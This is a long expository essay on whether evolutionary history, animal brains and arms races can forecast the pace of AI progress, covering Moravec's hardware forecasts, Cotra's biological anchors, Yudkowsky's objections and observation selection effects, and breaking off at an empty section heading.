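# Biological evolution and arms races as evidence for how fast technology and AI improve

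## What is being compared, and what an analogy has to show

Some forecasters use evolutionary arguments to estimate how fast technology, and artificial intelligence (AI) in particular, will improve. They compare it with the history of life, a very long record of growing abilities. Nervous systems went from a few cells to the human brain, and predators and prey changed in response to one another. Biologists can date much of this record from fossils. Forecasters have used it in several ways and reached conflicting conclusions. Some predict a date for human-level AI, some predict a sudden leap, and some conclude that no leap will be decisive.

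### When, how fast and how smoothly

People who forecast AI often confuse three things they want to know. The first is the AI timeline, an estimate of the date when AI will reach a stated level of capability. The second is pace, or how fast a capability grows. A convenient measure of pace is the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. A quantity that starts at 100 and doubles every two years reaches 3,200 after ten years. If it doubles every year, it reaches 102,400 in the same period.

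Smoothness is harder to define. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, defines a discontinuity as a jump in a measured capability and expresses its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and was rising by two units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) applies this method to 38 historical trends and classifies jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate and jumps of more than 100 years as large.

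The size of a jump depends on the curve fitted to the earlier points. The *Great Eastern*, a giant nineteenth-century steamship, was roughly 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which steepens faster.

Fast progress can be continuous. A quantity that doubles every week has no discontinuity, because anyone extrapolating the trend would have predicted each value. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the breadth of a human mind) applies this to the idea that AI systems will speed up the building of better AI systems. Each step would be only a little quicker than the last, so strictly there would be no jump, though the difference might not matter in practice to people living through it.

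Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and people disagree about how long it lasts and how smooth it is. The essay *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* points out that different writers can mean entirely different things by "slow", "fast" and "discontinuous". *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* reports that the discussion has shifted from fast versus slow to continuous versus discontinuous, and quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano on what continuity would look like. Christiano expects "merely very powerful" AI to come before incredibly powerful AI, so that AI could produce, say, 50% economic growth some years before it could produce 100%. If those are annual rates, the economy would double about every 1.7 years at first, and later every year.

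### Natural selection in outline

The biological half of the comparison rests mostly on natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives just three conditions for it, drawn up by the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation). Offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (inheritance). Some variants leave more offspring than others (differential reproduction). Charles Darwin used wolves as an illustration. A wolf with longer legs runs faster, catches more prey, is less likely to starve and so leaves more pups, which also have long legs. Over enough generations, long legs spread through the population.

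Differences in reproduction matter so much because most young never reproduce. Darwin calculated that a single pair of elephants, breeding unchecked, would have more than 19 million descendants after 750 years, a doubling time of about 32 years. Real elephant populations do not sustain that growth, and inherited traits make some elephants more likely than others to have young.

Gregory's *Understanding Natural Selection* (2009), a review of common misconceptions, divides adaptation into two steps. First, copying errors in DNA (mutations) and the reshuffling of existing variants produce new traits, regardless of whether they help. Then the traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common. Most mutations have no effect on survival or reproduction, most of the rest are harmful, and a small share are useful.

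Neither step involves foresight. A trait becomes common because it raises reproduction under current conditions, not because it will be useful a million years later, and it can become a handicap when conditions change. Gregory writes that natural selection "cannot have plans, goals, or intentions". Evolution therefore produced intelligence without aiming at it, whereas the people who build AI are aiming at something like it.

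The pace of evolution by natural selection depends on generation time. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007) describes two types, A and B, that differ only in generation time. Each individual splits into two copies of itself, which takes one day for A and two days for B. A takes over even though individuals of both types have exactly two offspring. The A population multiplies by 2 each day and the B population by √2, about 1.41, so starting from one of each, there are 1,024 As and 32 Bs after ten days.

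Real generation times differ far more than that. The biologist Richard Lenski began an experiment on 24 February 1988 with 12 flasks of the bacterium *E. coli*, moving 1% of each population to fresh food every day. The cells must double log₂100 ≈ 6.6 times a day to regrow a hundredfold, which fits the "nearly seven" daily doublings given by Spartan Science, a Michigan State University site. The populations had reached 82,000 generations by 2025, according to MSUToday. Texas Scientist's *A 75,000–Generation Contrast* likens 75,000 of them to the distance between a living person and human ancestors of 1.5 million years ago, which works out at 20 years per human generation. At those rates, if bacteria and humans changed equally per generation, bacteria would change almost 50,000 times as much per year. Anyone who quotes a "speed of evolution" therefore has to say whether they mean change per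 generation or per year.

Strong selection can also keep a population stable, so intense competition is not by itself a sign of rapid change. In some populations, each variant does better when it is rare, so the mix settles at a stable proportion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Darwin used his theory to explain why certain plants keep two forms of flower indefinitely.

### Three inferences from the history of life

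The most direct inference runs from evolutionary timescales to technological ones. It compares how many million years animal brains took to grow by some factor with how many years computers take to make what looks like the same progress. If the ratio between the two holds, one can calculate how long the remaining progress will take. Others look at the shape of the evolutionary record rather than its length. Little evolutionary time separates humans from apes, but humans have achieved vastly more, so AI too may improve sharply somewhere near the human level. Anyone who reasons this way should expect a large discontinuity and a brief takeoff.

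A separate inference is based on rivalry. In an evolutionary arms race, two lineages, such as a predator and its prey, each evolve in response to the other's adaptations. If such contests speed up evolution, then competition between AI companies, between states, or between attackers and defenders who both use AI should shorten doubling times compared with development without a rival. This prediction is about pace and gives no dates. It is complicated by the possibility that both sides keep changing without either gaining on the other.

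Another argument is that nature seems to contain no ultimate weapon, meaning a capability that opponents cannot effectively counter in the time they have. If hundreds of millions of years of predation produced none, perhaps decisive leaps are very hard to achieve, and we shouldn't expect any AI developer or system to pull so far ahead in one step that the rest cannot respond. This argument bears fairly directly on whether progress is smooth. AI Impacts argues that a large discontinuity would probably have to occur before one party could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

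Evolutionary history supports conflicting predictions. The gap between apes and humans is a reason to expect a leap, while the absence of an ultimate weapon is a reason not to. The pace of progress is a separate question, because AI could double in capability every few months while every competitor keeps up.

### The form of the argument

All of these are arguments by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the basic form of such arguments. We know that a source and a target are similar in some respects, and we infer that the target also has some further feature of the source, or a similar one. Here the source is evolution, the target is technology, and the feature is usually a speed.

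The bare form of argument by analogy accepts far too many weak arguments, and adding similarities does not fix this. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple life could exist on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But this added similarity weakens the case for life, because cold works against life and the warmer Mars was probably a better place for it.

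A good analogy needs a connection between the features. The philosopher Mary Hesse required the connection to be causal. Paul Bartha, more recently, asks for a clear link in the source between the known similarities and the inferred one, and for some reason to think the same link could hold in the target, with no critical difference in the way. For the pace of AI that comes to something like this:

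1. Evolution and technology share a cause of improvement, for instance selection among variants, growth in computing capacity, or pressure from rivals.
2. In evolution, that cause sets the speed.
3. Nothing about technology prevents the cause from setting the speed there as well.
4. So the two speeds are related.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Hesse's requirement is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and inferred a thirteenth, that pointed metal rods would attract it, without knowing of any cause that connected the properties. But Franklin could test his inference, and he wrote "Let the experiment be made". A forecaster of AI cannot run the experiment in advance, so must rely much more on knowing a cause that connects the properties being compared.

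The argument can fail in its choice of what to measure. Brain mass, reproductive success and the ability to do science need not rise together. Whether a technology counts as a discontinuity can also depend on the measure. AI Impacts estimates that nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate in energy released per weight of explosive, but weak evidence suggests they were not clearly more cost-effective than earlier explosives.

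The two processes may also lack a shared cause, or share one that doesn't determine how fast both of them go. Engineers choose their designs, while mutations are undirected, but technology could still qualify as a selection process. Godfrey-Smith holds that evolution by natural selection can work on directed variation, although selection may then explain less of the result. Even so, selection might not set the speed of technology. A population of elephants has to wait for useful mutations and then for calves to grow up, whereas a laboratory waits for money, hardware and ideas, and it isn't obvious whether its "generation" would be a product cycle, a training run or something else. If the shared cause is the bottleneck in only one of the two processes, their speeds can be unrelated. The contrast between blind evolution and purposeful research is also somewhat less sharp than it looks, since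 *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* observes that AI researchers have mostly worked towards narrow, measurable proxies for intelligence.

The cases may also be unrepresentative. AI Impacts looked for trends likely to contain jumps and found a jump of at least ten years in 20 of its 38 trends, a figure its researchers offer as a loose upper bound. Human evolution is also a hand-picked case. People discuss it because of how it turned out, and they could not have discussed it had it turned out otherwise, a bias known as an observation selection effect. Much of the long dispute between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was about which past events AI resembles.

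### Possibility, bound or rate

How much these faults matter depends on what the analogy is for. The least demanding use is to show that something is possible, or at least worth taking seriously. Human brains exist, so matter can be arranged to think, and disputes about doubling times don't affect that conclusion. Darwin used analogy in this modest way. In an 1860 letter, he wrote that the comparison with domestic breeding made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and he based his main case on the facts natural selection could explain.

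An analogy can also set a bound. If a process without foresight produced human intelligence using a certain amount of time or computation, then engineers who know what they want to build should need no more. This inference also assumes that engineers search at least as efficiently as natural selection did and that evolution's success was not a fluke. Even if both assumptions hold, the argument gives only an upper bound, and the true requirement could be just below that or far below it.

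The most ambitious use of an analogy is to give a rate. This can work when the same equations describe both systems. For example, the equations for the flow of an ideal fluid match those for the twisting of a solid, so an engineer can measure water in a system of pipes and calculate the stresses in a planned structure. Nobody has found such equations for brains and computers. Without them, anyone who says that a million years of evolution corresponds to one year of engineering is assuming that both figures measure the same quantity, that the same cause limits both processes, and that a ratio observed over one stretch of history will hold over the next.

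## Forecasts from animal brains and from evolution's total computation

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, spent about thirty years trying to use the history of animal brains to predict when machines would become intelligent. He needed to know how much computing a brain does, in units that also apply to computers, and how quickly computers were approaching that amount. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, produced estimates that included a much larger quantity, the total computing that all nervous systems had done by the time the human brain evolved.

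### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it unusually well, and he had spent his career writing computer vision programs that do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement. About a million nerve fibres carry the results to the brain, one for each small patch of the image, and each patch produces a new result about ten times a second. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reckoned that a program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection. That gives

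1,000,000 patches × 10 detections a second × 100 instructions = 1,000,000,000 instructions a second,

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The human brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied again and got 100 million MIPS, which is 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

That last multiplication is the weak step. It assumes, as Moravec put it in *Ripples and Puddles*, that the brain's other neurons work about as hard as those in the visual system, and nobody knows whether they do. He also scaled by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Scaling by neuron count would lower the answer to 1 million MIPS, since his own figures of 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain give a ratio of only 1,000. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) admits that scaling from the retina to the brain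 is a "risky extrapolation". But if computers double in power every year, being wrong by a factor of 100 moves the date by less than seven years.

One of Moravec's two checks used Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, or 1/30 of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. I don't think this check deserves much weight, since nobody has measured that efficiency and 1/300 sounds about as plausible.

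The other check used memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the junctions between neurons) stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have typically had about one megabyte per MIPS, so that much memory corresponds to about 100 million MIPS. This closely matches the earlier estimate, but the figure of one byte per synapse is a guess.

### Ten million times faster

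To estimate how fast brains evolved, Moravec looked at the largest nervous system alive at each time. In an essay in the online magazine Edge, he wrote that its mass had doubled about every 15 million years since the Cambrian period, when animals with nervous systems spread. Half a billion years contains 33 such doublings, which multiply the mass by about 10 billion. That takes a nervous system from half a microgram to about five kilograms, which fits his description of the record.

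Computers doubled much faster. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, gives a doubling time of two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, 18 months in the 1980s and one year by the late 1990s. With the middle figure,

15,000,000 years ÷ 1.5 years = 10,000,000.

By Moravec's figure for the doubling time of brains, computers gained capacity about ten million times faster than nervous systems did. The ratio is 7.5 million if computer capacity doubles every two years and 15 million if it doubles every year. Robin Hanson puts the doubling time of brains at more than twice Moravec's figure, which would more than double all three ratios.

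Moravec also reached ten million by another route. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* he matched the number of neurons in various extinct animals with the number of bits in the memory of large computers:

| Animals | Millions of years ago | Neurons | Year computers had about as many bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm-like animals | 570 | a few hundred | 1940 |
| Earliest vertebrates | 470 | 100,000 | 1955 |
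| Amphibians | 370 | a few million | 1965 |
| Small mammals | 220 | several hundred million | 1985 |
| Early primates | under 65 | several billion | 1995 |
| Apes | 30 | 20 billion | 2000 |
| Humans | 0 | 100 billion | about 2005 (expected) |

Overall, 570 million years of evolution correspond to 65 years of computing, a ratio of about 9 million. The ratio between neighbouring rows ranges from about 6 million to 16 million, which is fairly steady for data this rough.

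However, the growth partly reflects Moravec's choice of animals, which favors our own ancestors over contemporaries with more neurons. He said he was tracking the biggest nervous systems, but by his own account some dinosaurs had several billion neurons when those small mammals were alive. If he had used the dinosaurs instead, growth would have nearly stopped for 150 million years. The table also ends with humans, although African elephants have about 250 billion neurons.

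Even a perfectly steady ratio gives no date for human-level AI without a fixed point, such as the one from the retina calculation. Moravec acknowledged that matching one bit to one neuron was arbitrary, and that a different match would shift the dates without changing the slope. *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003) uses another fixed point. Animals took about 200 million years to get from the first nervous systems to brains as capable as a guppy's, and robots covered similar ground in about 20 years. Another 350 million years separate the first guppy-like brains from humans, so robots should need about 35 more years, reaching human level in 2038. This works only if, in his words, "evolutionary time roughly estimates engineering difficulty".

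There isn't much reason to believe that the ratio stays constant. Moravec attributed the factor of ten million to human foresight and culture, which allow bigger and quicker steps than blind evolution. This explains why the ratio should be large but not why it should be constant, and by his own figures it doubled between the 1970s and the 1990s. The two processes also have different limits. A bigger computer needs a buyer, while a bigger brain needs more food every day of an animal's life, and selection will favour it only if it leads to enough extra offspring to make up for that.

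### The animal ladder and its dates

Moravec expected robots to gain the abilities of animals in roughly the order in which those abilities evolved. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec 1991) describes four generations of robots. The first would follow fixed programs, like a reptile ruled by instinct. The second would learn from reward and punishment like a small mammal, the third would rehearse actions in a simulated world like a monkey, and the fourth would reason like a person. Moravec kept this sequence for years but changed the dates. The best-known version is his 2008 *Scientific American* article, *Rise of the Robots*.

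| Rung | 1991 version | 2003 version | 2008 version | Power needed (2008) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 2000–2010 | by 2020 | by 2010 | 20,000 MIPS |
| Mouse | 2010–2020 | about 2033 | no date | 100,000 MIPS |
| Monkey | 2020–2030 | about 2043 | no date | 5 million MIPS |
| Human | 2030–2040 | about 2053 | by 2040 | 100 million MIPS |

Moravec's forecast date for lizard-level robots moved from 2010 to 2020, then back to 2010 in 2008. His estimates of brains' computing power changed too. He rated a guppy's brain at 1,000 MIPS in 2003 and 10,000 MIPS in 2008, because he had raised his estimate of its weight from 0.01 grams to 0.1 grams.

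Moravec's lizard forecast for 2010 was wrong. He expected human-sized robots that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage, and that owners could program for almost any simple chore. The home robots of 2010 were mostly small vacuum cleaners that bumped around the room. In 2026, people can buy vacuum cleaners that map the home, as he foresaw, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but a robot that does general housework is still not an ordinary household product.

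Lack of computing power can't explain this. An ordinary desktop computer passed 10,000 MIPS in 2008, and one with 20,000 MIPS has been cheap for well over a decade. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec wrote that if raw power was not enough, we would eventually find animal or human skills that robots could not match even with as much computer power as the whole brain. Household robots in 2026 come close to fitting that description, since computing power equal to a lizard's brain has not been enough to make them as competent as a lizard. This doesn't show that brains have some ability that computers lack, because hands, batteries, training data and price could all be holding robots back.

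Moravec's forecast date for human-level robots, 2040, has not arrived, but he has already been proved wrong about the order in which abilities would appear. He expected abstract reasoning and general conversation to come last, after robots had learned to move around and manipulate the world. AI systems that can hold a conversation, write software and explain a legal contract arrived before any robot that can reliably clean a kitchen.

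Moravec gave half of the explanation himself. In *The Universal Robot* he argued that reasoning is easier for machines than seeing and moving, because our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years perfecting perception and perhaps less than 100,000 years on rational thought. Chess programs had already reached grandmaster level while robots struggled to pick up chess pieces. He didn't expect that common sense and fluent language could also come early. In an exchange published with his 1998 paper, he argued that a bottom-up evolution of robots would create "the necessary foundation" for full intelligence (Hanson and Moravec, 1998). Language models mostly skipped that foundation by learning from an enormous store of text that people had already written. Nobody had a comparable record of how hands move when they fold a shirt. Evolution had no such store of text to learn from, so the order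 in which animals acquired their abilities turned out to be a poor guide to the order in which machines would.

### Moravec's review of his own predictions

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes how his estimates had changed since the early 1970s. At first he compared switching operations in brains and in circuits and got 10¹² operations a second, which he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could supply in about ten years. By the late 1970s he expected a sufficiently powerful supercomputer in about 20 years, if people worked as hard on it as the weapons laboratories did on their supercomputers. In the mid-1980s the retina calculation gave him 10¹³, and he expected a $10,000 machine to reach that by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he switched to scaling by volume, which gave 10¹⁴, and expected a $1,000 personal computer to reach that by about 2030.

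His estimate of the computing power required rose a hundredfold in about twenty years, and his forecast date moved from the mid-1980s to 2030. The later dates were more stable, partly because computer prices fell faster than he had assumed, offsetting the higher requirement.

This was a very good hardware forecast. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card that went on sale in 2025 for $1,999, does about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second. An arithmetic operation on a graphics card isn't quite the same as an instruction on a 1990s processor, but the difference matters little for a forecast made some thirty years ahead.

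The difficulty is getting from hardware to intelligence. Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would have the computing power needed for human-level AI by 2010, and a personal computer by about 2030. Critics sometimes claim that he predicted human-level AI itself for 2010, which is a little unfair. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* he explained that the cheaper machine mattered more because nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to do the work of one person when millions of people were available for much less.

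His best evidence that hardware was the bottleneck came from what he called "the big freeze". From 1960 to 1990, computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, but AI researchers kept buying cheaper machines and stayed at about 1 MIPS. When the power available to them started to grow after 1990, programs began to recognise speech and drive cars. Hanson asked him whether progress depended on the median researcher's computer. If so, one could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. Hanson meant this as an awkward implication, but companies later did something similar when they concentrated huge amounts of computing in a few training runs.

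Moravec's colleagues had doubted the link from the start. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), a note filed under the initials of his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, says that even a billion times more processing power might not be enough with the ideas then available, and that existing computers might be enough with the right program. It concedes that the quickest route to AI might well include the millionfold increase Moravec wanted. Fifty years later, that concession looks more accurate than the suggestion that 1976 computers might be enough.

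### Counting neurons

A looser version of the ladder is still in use. Paul Christiano has suggested comparing AI with what evolution could do at each scale. Each tenfold increase in computing is very roughly one step along the sequence from insects to small fish, lizards, rats, crows, primates and humans. Neuron counts show a similar progression: about 300 for the worm *C. elegans*, 250,000 for an ant, 1 million for a honeybee, 16 million for a frog, 2 billion for a dog, 28 billion for a chimpanzee and 86 billion for a human.

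This ladder is appealing because it makes a growth rate easy to picture. If computing power doubles every year, each tenfold rung takes 3.3 years. If it grows fivefold a year, each rung takes 1.4 years, and the five rungs from honeybee to human take about seven years.

But an animal's neuron count is only loosely tied to its abilities. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans. A brown bear has more than four times as many as a dog, and few people would guess that from watching the two animals. It is also unclear what "dog-level" AI would be. One reasonable definition is a system that would do about as well as a dog if it controlled a dog's body. Such a system might be far better than any human at some task that dogs have never needed to do. Comparing AI with animal brains can suggest that something important may happen within a few more factors of ten, but we can't use the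 comparison to predict what it will be.

### The evolution anchor

Cotra's report tried to estimate when someone could afford to train a transformative AI, meaning one that changes the world on roughly the scale of the industrial revolution. During training, a system learns from data, and researchers measure the computation this takes in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. Cotra used six "anchors", which are guesses, based on biology, at how many FLOPs training might take. Most combined the size of the human brain with assumptions about how much data a model of that size would need. The lowest was based only on the computation in one human childhood, about 10²⁴ FLOPs.

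The highest was the evolution anchor. It treats the whole of evolution as one long training run and adds up the work of every nervous system in it:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations a second each × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ operations.

The 10¹⁶ seconds is roughly the time since nervous systems appeared (550 million years is 1.7 × 10¹⁶ seconds). The animals are mostly nematodes, tiny worms that vastly outnumber all other animals with neurons. A nematode has about 300 neurons, so 10⁴ operations a second allows about 30 per neuron.

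Other estimates of the same quantity are 10⁴³ and 10⁴⁵. It's hard to say that any of these is wrong, because nobody knows how many worms lived in the Cambrian.

Cotra's model takes a weighted average of each anchor's probability that a given amount of computation would be enough to train transformative AI. The evolution anchor has a weight of 10%, so it can add at most ten percentage points to the total, and it adds most of them only when training runs become enormous. According to *Biological Anchors*, a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, Cotra's report put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

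The figure of 10⁴¹ is best treated as a high estimate because evolution was not directed at intelligence and was a very inefficient way to produce it. Modern training methods calculate which small changes to a network will reduce its errors, whereas evolution relied on chance mutations. Engineers can also use what evolution produced, by studying human brains and training networks on human writing.

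*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) objects that nematodes account for over 90% of the 10⁴¹ estimate of evolution's total computation, although their computation had no bearing on how humans evolved, and concludes that the number is meaningless. This criticism seems right to me if 10⁴¹ is a best guess, but it doesn't work against 10⁴¹ as an upper bound, because leaving out irrelevant worms would only lower the requirement. If they make up 90% of the total, removing them brings it down to 10⁴⁰.

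The estimate could also be too low, because it counts nervous systems but not the world in which they lived. An engineer rerunning evolution on a computer would have to simulate an environment, with its oceans, weather and predators, and a detailed simulation could take far more computation than the brains inside it. So 10⁴¹ is an upper bound only for someone who can use a crude environment or recorded data, as today's AI developers largely do.

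### How far away is 10⁴¹?

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the largest published training run had used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The remaining gap is

10⁴¹ ÷ (5 × 10²⁶) = 2 × 10¹⁴,

or a little over 14 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If the computation in the largest run grows fivefold a year, closing the gap takes log(2 × 10¹⁴) ÷ log 5 ≈ 20 years, which gives about 2045. Better algorithms allow the same result with less computation. If they also improve threefold a year, the effective growth is fifteenfold, and the time falls to about 12 years, or 2037.

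This much computation is surprisingly only 12 or 20 years away. Uncertainty about the worms hardly matters, because raising the requirement from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁵ adds less than three and a half years if computation grows fifteenfold a year.

The growth rates are a much bigger problem. Suppose the largest run today costs $100 million, which is probably too low, and the price of computation halves every two years. On the 20-year path, the final run would cost about 10¹⁹ dollars, or roughly 100,000 times the world's current annual output. Even on the 12-year path, it would cost around $500 trillion, more than four times that output. So fivefold growth must slow well before anyone reaches the evolution anchor, unless AI makes the economy vastly larger first or computation gets cheaper much faster than it has so far.

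So 2037 and 2045 are dates for reaching a deliberately high requirement on a growth path that nobody could afford to follow to the end, not forecasts of when AI will reach human level. If the true requirement is far below 10⁴¹, as most people who use the anchor believe, AI could reach human level long before either date.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that forecasting AI from biology in this way is a mistake. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he imagines debates with Moravec, Cotra's employer and others who have made such forecasts. He argues that the arrival of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. By his account, Moravec had a good graph of only the first of these and none of the other two.

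Yudkowsky thinks biology can't be used to predict when human-level AI will arrive, because brains and computers use computation so differently. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer. We can see that this is absurd because we know how differently brains and computers use energy. He thinks forecasts based on the brain's computation would seem equally absurd if we knew as much about how each uses computation.

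He notes that most neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain can do only about 100 steps one after another in the time it takes to recognise a face. It makes up for this by doing many things at once. A fast serial processor can do the work of 1,000 slow parallel ones by taking their operations in turn, but the slow ones generally can't match it on 1,000 steps that each depend on the last. Some tasks that take a brain a great deal of computation should therefore take a computer very little.

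He concludes from this that biological estimates are likely to be too high. Knowledge of how to build AI accumulates, so the computing power required keeps falling, and whoever builds it first will probably use a method that needs less computation than the one in the forecast. When he first encountered the evolutionary estimate, in about 2006, he considered it ridiculous because its main appeal was that people could follow the method without any idea how to design a mind.

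Defenders of Cotra's report reply that it never assumed AI developers would imitate evolution. Its anchors are rough guides to how much computation might be enough, and the model allows for better algorithms. Yudkowsky answers that it allowed for far too little improvement. In Cotra's model, the computation needed for a given task halved every two to three years. He argued that projecting this rate backwards from 2021 implies that someone using the techniques of 2006 could have matched any achievement of modern AI with about 50 times as much computing power. He doesn't believe that, and I find it hard to believe too.

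The energy comparison is less convincing. A resource is useful for forecasting if having more of it makes the product better. Researchers have repeatedly improved AI systems by training them with more computation, but never just by supplying more watts to the same chips. Computation is therefore a better measure than energy, though this doesn't make a human brain's 10¹⁴ operations equivalent to a computer's 10¹⁴.

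Yudkowsky's argument weakens forecasts that centre a date on a biological number more than it weakens the use of such a number as an upper bound. In a way it supports an upper bound, because if evolution's figure of 10⁴¹ is predictably too high, the true figure is below it.

### What became of the 2020 forecast

Cotra's median of 2052 now looks late to many forecasters, and by 2022 she had already moved her own estimate to about 2040. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) examines what went wrong, relying on John Crox's 2025 review of a later model that the researcher Tom Davidson had based on Cotra's. Crox compared the assumptions of both models with Epoch AI's data and found that effective compute, the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms, had been growing by a factor of 10.7 a year, while the models had assumed 3.6.

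Most of the error came from the estimate of how fast algorithms improve. Cotra had relied mainly on a 2020 study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained several systems until each matched AlexNet, a well-known 2012 system, and found that the computation required had fallen 44-fold in seven years. That meant it had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of roughly 1.7 times a year. Cotra suspected that progress on a broad and difficult task would be slower, so she assumed about 1.3 times a year. Epoch AI's estimate for recent frontier systems is 3 times a year. Alexander explains the difference by arguing that AlexNet's task was easy and researchers had already found most of the savings, whereas there was still plenty to find at the frontier. Cotra had warned in the report that she'd spent less time on this part than on any other.

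When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the model's central estimate moved to 2030. The same correction changes the forecast from the evolution anchor. In 2020 the largest training runs used about 10²³ operations, 18 orders of magnitude short of the anchor's 10⁴¹. Closing that gap would take 32 years at a growth rate of 3.6 times a year, or about 17 years at 10.7 times.

None of this involved the biology. Alexander observes that the highest and lowest anchors more or less cancel out, and that removing all but the most plausible one (a human-sized brain that learns tasks lasting hours or days) barely changes the forecast. He takes this as mild support for the method, though he admits it may have been luck. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues, by contrast, that the computation required for human-level AI was the hard part of the problem, that Cotra got it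 seriously wrong, and that averaging several bad guesses doesn't produce a good one. It adds that recent progress owes a lot to "test-time compute", the computation a model does while working on an answer, whereas Cotra's model counted only the computation used in training.

The two also disagree about who won the argument. *Contra Alexander's half defence* says Yudkowsky did, because he expected AI sooner. Alexander agrees that Yudkowsky was right about the direction, but notes that the new paradigm Yudkowsky thought might overturn the calculations has not appeared. Progress since 2020 has come largely from more computation and steadily better algorithms, much as Cotra supposed. Yudkowsky also made very few numerical forecasts that anyone could test. When he did make some in 1999, he expected a self-improving AI to surpass humanity around 2020 and a war fought with nanotechnology before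 2015.

I think the biological part of Cotra's forecast remains untested. An error of a factor of two or three in yearly growth moved the answer by twenty years, and would have done so whatever the anchors were. We can't test the anchors until somebody builds the kind of AI they describe and we can see how much computation it took.

### Was evolution lucky?

Even as an upper bound, the evolution anchor assumes that another 10⁴¹ operations of the same sort would produce intelligence again. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), examine whether this assumption is justified. It is hard to justify because of an observation selection effect. Even if intelligent life evolves on only one suitable planet in a trillion, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it did. If the odds were one in a trillion, rerunning evolution until it produced intelligence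 would take about 10⁵³ operations on average.

The same effect undermines Moravec's idea that evolutionary time measures difficulty. Suppose a step takes 10 billion years on average, and planets stay habitable for 5 billion. On the planets where the step happens in time, it takes 2.3 billion years on average. If the step were a hundred times harder, taking 1,000 billion years on average, it would happen on far fewer planets, but on those planets it would take 2.5 billion years on average. Observers on the successful planets would see almost the same delay in both cases.

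How worried we should be depends on how to reason from our own existence, which is disputed. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should think of yourself as a random member of the observers who actually exist. A large enough universe will contain some observers even if intelligence is extremely rare, so your existence is little evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, and the worry remains. Under the self-indication assumption, you should also favour theories on which more observers exist. Many more observers exist if intelligence evolves easily, so on this view your existence is strong evidence that it was not very hard to evolve. Critics of self-indication object that it makes you almost certain of any theory that implies enough observers, before you have looked at any other evidence.

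Shulman and Bostrom get around much of this problem by looking at convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar abilities. Our existence guarantees that our own ancestors became intelligent, but not that octopuses or crows did. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system at most. Yet octopuses learn and solve problems, and some crows make tools. Complex learning evolved from simple nervous systems several times, so that part of the path to human intelligence probably wasn't a fluke.

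Convergence doesn't show that every step toward human intelligence was likely. Humans, crows and octopuses all inherited complex cells from the same ancestors, so the steps that produced those cells could have been extremely improbable. The last step to human intelligence may also have been very unlikely, since no octopus or crow has developed science or anything like human language. If it was, 10⁴¹ operations might not be enough for someone who had to start with worms. AI developers don't have to start there, because they already have a great deal of human writing.

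## Growth rates extrapolated from the history of life

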